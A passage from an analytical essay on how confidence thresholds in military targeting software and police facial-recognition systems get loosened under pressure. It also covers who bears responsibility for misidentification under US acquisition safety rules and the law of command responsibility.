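Bombing increased at the same time. The coalition dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, more than twice as many as a year earlier, so deaths could have risen even if individual strikes had not become riskier. The campaign also moved into dense cities such as Mosul.

Better records of predicted and actual deaths could have separated these effects, but Marc Garlasco, a military adviser to the Dutch peace organization PAX, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never compared the two. Airwars director Chris Woods said there was strong evidence that lower cut-off values led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but the article doesn't include supporting data.

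The Pentagon stopped using non-combatant casualty cut-off values in 2018 because it did not find them "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the earlier limit of zero was far stricter than the law required and prolonged the war, which gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. He may be right that a limit of zero can lead to more deaths. But without a number, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether commanders have become more permissive, especially now that the Pentagon has largely dismantled its civilian harm program.

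### British police and the lost leads

The third case has far lower stakes but much clearer records. British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software suggests possible matches above a confidence threshold. This is a display threshold, because a trained operator and an investigating officer must then review the matches.

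Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, described in December 2025 what internal police documents showed about that threshold:

1. In September 2024, police chiefs learned of a review by the National Physical Laboratory, which the Home Office had commissioned. The software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.
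2. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.
3. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.
4. The following month, the council's decision was reversed.

According to the documents, the stricter threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

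Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At that volume, the stricter threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500. A possible match may be the wrong person, so the number of real leads lost depends on how many of the 14,000 searches had found the right one. If nearly all had, the police would have lost about three-quarters of their real leads. They would have lost none if only 3,500 had and the stricter threshold kept all of those.

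The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the laboratory's tests, the usual setting returned the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person's photograph was in the database. But investigators with a picture of a stranger don't know, as testers do, whether that person is in the database. The published figures don't show how many of the lost matches were right, which the council would have needed to know to judge whether the reversal was worthwhile.

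The harm from the looser setting is also uncertain. The laboratory found that, at certain settings, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. The Home Office and the council refused to reveal the current threshold.

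The Home Office said the manual checks had always been in place and that it had asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue. It had also bought a new algorithm that can run without significant demographic differences, and planned to test it in early 2026. A better algorithm could reduce the bias without losing so many leads, which was not possible with the old one at any threshold.

### Drift and authorized change

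A limit drifts when many small choices loosen it and nobody with authority approves the overall result. Most of the changes in these cases were authorized, so they were not drift.

| Limit | Reported change | Who changed it | Pressure | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender's confidence threshold (the IDF denies using such a system) | Lower on some days, by an unknown amount | Officers of unknown rank | Demands for more targets | At least some users |
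| Israeli casualty allowance | From usually 0–5 to 20 | The military leadership | The October 7 attack | Officers involved in strikes |
| US casualty cut-off value | Up to 10 in some areas, with approval at a lower level | The Pentagon | Fleeting targets | The military; the public after about half a year |
| British matching threshold | Back to the looser setting within about a month | Police leaders | Complaints about lost leads | Police leaders; the public after more than a year |

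The clearest example of drift is B.'s account of lowering the threshold on days without enough targets. Some units' treatment of an entry in Lavender as proof may be another, if the IDF is right that its policy forbade this. The Israeli order of October 7, by contrast, came from the top of the military with an exact time and limit, and the leadership later tightened it in the same way.

Headquarters or national leaders made most of these changes. A locked floor could stop a junior officer from lowering the threshold, but not the headquarters that sets the floor. An expiry date would at least force those who made the change to renew the decision, and a log would record that they had made it.

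The British case is also a warning to people who want the program office to fix the threshold. A central body chose the stricter setting based on laboratory tests, and individual forces apparently could not change it. But the forces lobbied for a reversal and got one in about a month. A program office under pressure from commanders in a war might give in just as quickly. Central control did have the advantage of making the reversal a single, documented decision. If each force had quietly changed its own threshold, reporters might never have found out.

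### Why the pressure usually points one way

In all three cases, a strict limit had an obvious drawback. Israeli officers had too few targets, American commanders watched targets get away, and British detectives ran searches that found no match. These problems showed up within hours or days, and someone complained about them.

The harm from a loose limit was much harder to see. Israeli officers often didn't learn whom they had killed, and the Pentagon didn't compare its forecasts with the results. British police don't know how many innocent people they questioned because of a false match. A commander who receives daily complaints about abstentions but almost no reports of errors will probably conclude that the threshold is too strict, even if it is too loose.

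This is a problem for any arrangement in which users can influence the setting, including by informally lobbying a program office. It also suggests that a headquarters could, instead of taking the control away, require a unit to check a random sample of its identifications before asking for a lower threshold. Such a check may not be enough, since finding that 10% of the people in a sample of Lavender's results were wrongly marked led to wider use of the system. It would restrain a unit only if someone decided beforehand how much error is too much.

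### Refusals that nobody hears about

These cases show that people sometimes loosen limits under pressure, but not how often. Journalists investigate when many civilians die or an official leaks a document, so a commander's refusal to lower a threshold usually goes unreported.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose commanders face pressure to loosen 100 limits and give in on 10 of them. If 30% of the loosened limits become public but only 1% of the refusals do, outsiders will hear of about three loosened limits for every refusal. They might conclude that commanders give in about three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

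A few refusals to strike are known. A retired officer told Military Times that in 2014 US commanders identified seven buildings in Raqqa that ISIS used as headquarters, but did not strike them because they were too close to civilians. The decision not to fire at Mullah Omar also became public, largely because people came to see it as a mistake. Kingsley also reports that some Israeli commanders tried hard to maintain standards while others abandoned restraint.

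A fair estimate of how often pressure loosens limits would need records of every request to loosen one, including those a superior refused and those an officer considered but never sent. The logs proposed for confidence thresholds would record only actual changes, so they would have to add refused requests to show how often commanders resist the pressure.

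## Who answers for the risk

In the United States, acquisition officials and commanders both answer for the deaths that follow a wrong identification. Acquisition officials formally accept a system's known hazards before troops use it, and commanders answer for the attacks they order. Even a complete log of requests and threshold changes would not settle responsibility for those deaths. A threshold concerns both groups because it is a property of the equipment and also a decision about how much doubt to tolerate in an attack.

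### How acquisition officials accept a hazard

Program offices follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list every condition that could lead to a mishap, which the standard defines as an event causing unintentional death, injury or damage. They then rate each possible mishap by severity and probability.

The four severity categories are catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Anything that could kill someone is catastrophic. Combining the severity with the probability gives a risk level, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who may accept each level. For a mishap that could kill, the scheme works like this:

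| Probability level | Example figures | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Remote | One in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Improbable | Below one in a million | Medium | Program manager |

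A program manager runs one program, a program executive officer oversees a group of programs, and a component acquisition executive is the top acquisition official of a military service. The figures come from an optional appendix, and programs may define their own figures if they document them.

Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a "user representative" must formally concur. The representative is a command or agency that represents the system's future users, at the same rank as the official who accepts the risk. It need not be the theater command that eventually uses the system. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a contractor's briefing on the rules, describes the concurrence as a recommendation, so the official can still refuse the risk.

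Misidentification fits this process reasonably well, because a crew that fires at a friendly truck intends to fire but not to kill friendly troops. But deaths that the enemy causes after a system abstains probably don't count as mishaps. If so, the process counts only one of the two errors that a threshold trades against each other, and officials who rely on it will tend to prefer strict settings, even though commanders face the consequences of both errors.

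The standard's categories are also coarse. A wrong attack on a lone driver and one on a full bus both count as catastrophic. A hazard could become 250 times as likely and stay in the "remote" band, going from one in 500,000 to one in 2,000. One passage of the standard requires a new acceptance whenever the risk turns out to be higher than officials had recognized, but another mentions only a higher risk level, so under that passage alone an increase within the band would not require anyone to sign again.

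The current version includes a change from September 2023. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the change added a definition of civilian harm and listed measures against such harm among the requirements that programs should identify and write into a system's specifications. A program office could make a minimum abstention threshold one of these requirements.

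A Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard. DeLuca and Vega wrote in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the Air Force would prepare a Revision F if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. None seems to have appeared, and GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the 2023 change as the latest version.

### A threshold change that needs a higher signature

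In the invented test of 1,000 objects, 0.9% of declarations were wrong at a threshold of 0.97 and 2% at 0.90. Suppose a person reviews every declaration and catches nine out of ten wrong ones, and each error the reviewer misses leads to a fatal attack on a friendly or civilian vehicle.

| Threshold | Wrong declarations | Fatal mistakes per declaration | Probability level | Risk level | Who signs |
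|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.9% | 0.09% | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| 0.90 | 2% | 0.2% | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |

Lowering the threshold roughly doubles the hazard and moves the decision up one level. The user representative must then be more senior too.

The risk level depends heavily on how many wrong declarations the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, both settings are high risks, and if they catch 96%, both are serious risks. An official's authority to sign may therefore depend on a catch rate that nobody has tested. The Army made this kind of assumption when it relied on Patriot crews to catch the software's errors.

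The risk level also depends on what engineers count. The Department of Defense lets them measure rates per missile firing, per flight hour or over the life of one item, among other options. If a single system makes 2,000 declarations in its lifetime, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is over 80% even at the stricter setting, which makes the hazard "frequent" and the risk high. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 would be a "frequent" hazard and a high risk if counted per engagement, but a "remote" hazard and only a serious risk if counted per friendly flight.

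Tests may not settle how likely an error is. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 faultless declarations, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. When programs lack data, they may use verbal descriptions of likelihood, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item." Two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether that describes a new recognition system.

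An acceptance of risk is also limited to a given system configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, according to Gill. A threshold is plausibly an operating parameter, so a commander who changes it may operate the system outside the accepted conditions even if the software stays the same. Taking the system to a new theater could have the same effect.

A program office could prevent this by getting signatures for several settings before fielding. In the example, a list that included 0.90 would need the component acquisition executive's approval. This approach would fit the compromise of allowing adjustment within tested limits. However, a program manager who wants to avoid the more senior review would have a reason to leave out looser settings or to assume that reviewers perform very well.

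The standard also ranks ways of reducing a hazard. Designing it out comes first, followed by engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards that can kill. By that ranking, software that blocks any threshold below 0.95 is better protection than an order to units not to set one.

### When a commander changes the setting after fielding

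Commanders make their own risk decisions for each operation, and these overlap with the acquisition process once a system is in the field. In Gill's account, the commander's decision in effect becomes the users' concurrence, but acquisition officials still have to formally accept any high or serious risk. A commander who lowers the abstention threshold can therefore agree to the added risk on the users' behalf, but can't formally accept it for the acquisition officials.

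If a risk turns out to be higher than expected, the official can accept it for a limited time while engineers work on a fix. The alternative is to stop using the system, which Gill says the forces that need it generally find unacceptable. Her briefing relied partly on a draft guidebook and is no longer recent, so it is better evidence of how practitioners understood the rules than of which rules bind a commander today.

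Army doctrine seems to give commanders more authority. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, the Army's targeting manual makes them the final approval authority for targeting and for how much risk is acceptable. The two rules are compatible if one covers equipment hazards and the other covers mission risks. But lowering a threshold changes both the hazards and the risks, and a commander could reasonably believe that the manual already permits this.

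### Ordering an attack and failing to stop a crime

Under criminal law, a commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it, even if someone else carries it out. A commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilians requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, the attacker must intentionally direct the attack at civilians. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. By that standard, a commander who ordered attacks on everything above a threshold while knowing that most of the identifications were wrong could be criminally liable. A commander who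 accepted a measured error rate of 2% probably would not be liable on that basis alone.

The duty to prevent and punish comes from Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and from customary law. A commander breaches it by failing to take feasible steps when they know, or have enough information to realize, that a person under their control has committed a crime or is about to. Software can't commit a crime, so this duty doesn't make a commander guilty of the software's errors. It could apply if operators knowingly approved attacks on civilians, or if a unit lowered its threshold to the point of recklessness and the commander ignored the reports.

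How hard a commander must look for such information is disputed. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in 2001 that a superior is not liable merely for neglecting to find out. The Rome Statute also covers commanders who "should have known", generally a stricter standard. Australia and Britain have joined that treaty, but the United States has not.

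A standard that depends on what commanders knew can discourage them from checking how well a threshold works. If regular checks of the system's identifications show that many are wrong, the commander has to act on the results. Without checks, a prosecutor has less evidence of what the commander knew. Mandatory checks would remove this advantage.

Fairness requires more than the legal minimum. Before anyone blames a commander for a threshold, the commander should have known at least:

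- how often declarations at that setting were wrong in tests, and how many cases the tests included;
- what terrain, sensors and mix of objects the testers used;
- how many of the software's errors human reviewers were supposed to catch, and how many they did catch;
- whether anyone had since changed the model, the sensors or the threshold.

A commander who has this information and still lowers the threshold can fairly be held responsible for the result. It would be unfair to blame a commander who has only a confidence score for a hidden flaw in that score, though it may be fair to ask why they relied on it without knowing more.

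### Ninety seconds with another country's software

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article in 2026 about a commander in this position. In its opening scene, a coalition partner's model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer to give advice.

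The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, improvises a question for the partner's staff, and authorizes the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander still thinks about it for six months because no procedure existed and the improvised one could have been wrong.

Australian commanders answer to Australian law even when another country built the tool. Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles, but the article argues that published doctrine doesn't yet specify the standard for a commander who relies on a recommendation that they "neither built nor reviewed". In practice, they work to whatever standard the partner country has built into the tool. If that standard includes an abstention threshold, a foreign program office may have decided how uncertain a recommendation can be and still reach an Australian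 commander.

The article offers five draft procedures for units to try:

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each.
2. Staff flag recommendations that rest on suspect data or a recently updated model.
3. A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
4. The legal officer works through five set questions.
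5. The unit reviews AI-derived strikes afterward and keeps records that higher headquarters can combine.

From the first procedure, the commander would learn which model produced the 0.94, but not how often targets with that score turn out to be real. The fifth could eventually supply that figure, provided the unit learns what it hit. The most useful of the legal officer's five questions is probably whether the evidence without the AI is enough to show that the target is lawful, but answering all five in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each.

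British policy is equally hard to translate into a threshold. Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", The Cove reports, while NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". Unlike the American table, neither phrase identifies a risk owner or the rank of official who must accept a given chance of error. But the American table names acquisition officials, not the person who has 90 seconds to decide.

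### How much of the outcome the operator determines

Procedures like these assume that the person at the end of the process makes a real difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much. For a weapon whose software classifies each object and whose operator decides whether to attack, the formula is:

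operator's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final decision to attack or not, and Y is the software's classification. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the classification, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The operator's share is zero if the classification reveals the decision completely and 100% if it reveals nothing about it.

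In an invented example, the software recommends attacking half of the objects, and the operator overrules both kinds of recommendation equally often:

| Recommendations the operator overrules | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

In the last row, an operator who flips a coin overrules half of the recommendations and gets a share of 100%, because the formula measures independence from the software, whether or not that independence is well founded. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their weapon example by assuming a rational operator who makes the best use of all the information.

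Even so, they find that the operator's share is often small. It depends mostly on how well the operator and the software can each tell targets from other objects. In their example, where one object in five is a target, the operator's share falls below 20% if the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero at three times. The share is about 40% to 60% if both are equally good, and about 60% to 80% if both are equally poor.

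The model treats an operator who must approve each attack the same as one who can only stop it, because both receive the same information. But the model leaves out time, which matters a great deal when the operator has only seconds to step in.

Douer and Meyer's results for mismatched thresholds are most relevant to operators who work with a threshold someone else set. Like Ralston, they calculate the best threshold from the mix of objects and how serious each kind of error is. When the software is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if both use similar thresholds. The share rises to between 40% and 50% if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. Although the software is still better at telling targets apart, the operator then has good reason to distrust some of its recommendations.

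Differences that large are plausible. In Ralston's example, the best threshold rises by a factor of 99 when the share of unknown aircraft that are friendly goes from 50% to 99%. An operator who knows the program office assumed 50% can correct for it by demanding much more evidence before an attack.

However, the model assumes that the operator knows the software's threshold and has an independent view of the object, such as video when the software uses radar. An operator who sees only a marker on a screen has neither. If the program office hides the threshold, or a headquarters changes it without telling the crew, the operator can't make the correction and will probably contribute less than the model predicts. The model also allows the operator to attack objects the software rejects, but a display threshold may keep those objects off the screen.

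A small share for the operator doesn't mean nobody is responsible. The formula separates the operator from the software but doesn't divide the rest among the engineers, the program office and the commander. It also averages over many decisions, so it can't show who was at fault in a particular strike. Douer and Meyer are mainly concerned that operators will be blamed for outcomes they barely influenced. This could easily happen to an Israeli analyst who spends 20 seconds checking that Lavender's target is a man.

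That result also casts doubt on part of the safety standard. Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, the Department of Defense tells programs to rate software by how much control it has. If software acts alone and could kill, developers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code. If a person must complete the command and the system has independent safeguards, developers can skip analyzing the code. Requiring a person to complete the command is a weak reason to skip that analysis if the person nearly always follows the software.

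### Approval authority in late 2026

Some of the job titles in the 2020 rules are out of date. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. Program managers report directly to the new executives, each of whom is to be a "single accountable official", according to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026).

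In the Air Force, the new executives can also decide whether most programs move forward, except certain major and special-interest programs. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) tells readers of the service's process guide to treat the old title as the new one until policy is updated. By the same logic, the new executives would sign for serious risks, such as the risk posed by the 0.97 threshold in the example. The reorganization aims to deliver weapons as quickly as possible, so an official under pressure to field a system may also have to decide whether its error rate is acceptable. Program executive officers had a similar conflict, but speed is now an explicit goal of the job.

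The change on the command side could matter more, but the evidence for it is thin. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, an article on the website of the software company SoftwareSeni, summarizes a Bloomberg report of June 25, 2026. According to this summary, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it or releasing the text. Commanders would reportedly monitor strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, instead of approving each one in advance.

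If that is accurate, an identification above the threshold could lead to an attack unless someone objects in time. The threshold would then partly replace a commander's approval, and there would be a much stronger case that whoever set it authorized the strike. Without the text, we cannot tell which weapons the doctrine covers or whether it makes anyone responsible for setting the threshold.

### Unforeseen missions and unmeasured risks

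Both systems of accountability have a gap. Acquisition officials accept risk for missions they can't foresee. The user representative may agree to a threshold for desert warfare years before a unit takes the system into a city. Gill's reading is that the acceptance no longer applies there, but the unit may never have seen the document that limits it. Program offices must track changes in users and missions after fielding, but they can do so only if units report them.

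A program office could avoid the problem on paper by describing the accepted conditions broadly. That would repeat the mistake of Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognizing missiles. It would be safer to state the conditions narrowly, including the threshold, the assumed share of hostile objects and the expected performance of reviewers, and to give every unit a copy. A commander could then see when a mission falls outside those conditions.

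The information a commander lacks is harder to supply. Suppose a unit under attack wants a threshold of 0.85, which nobody has tested. The commander knows what harm an abstention could cause but has no error rate to weigh against it. Taking responsibility makes it clear whom to blame if the strike goes wrong, without making the identification any more reliable.

Passing the decision to a more senior official wouldn't help much, because that official would have no error rate for the setting either. The official could accept the risk for a short period, which would at least limit how long the unit could use the setting, and require checks on known vehicles in the meantime. Even this takes hours or days to arrange, so a commander with 90 seconds can rely only on settings that someone has already tested and signed for.
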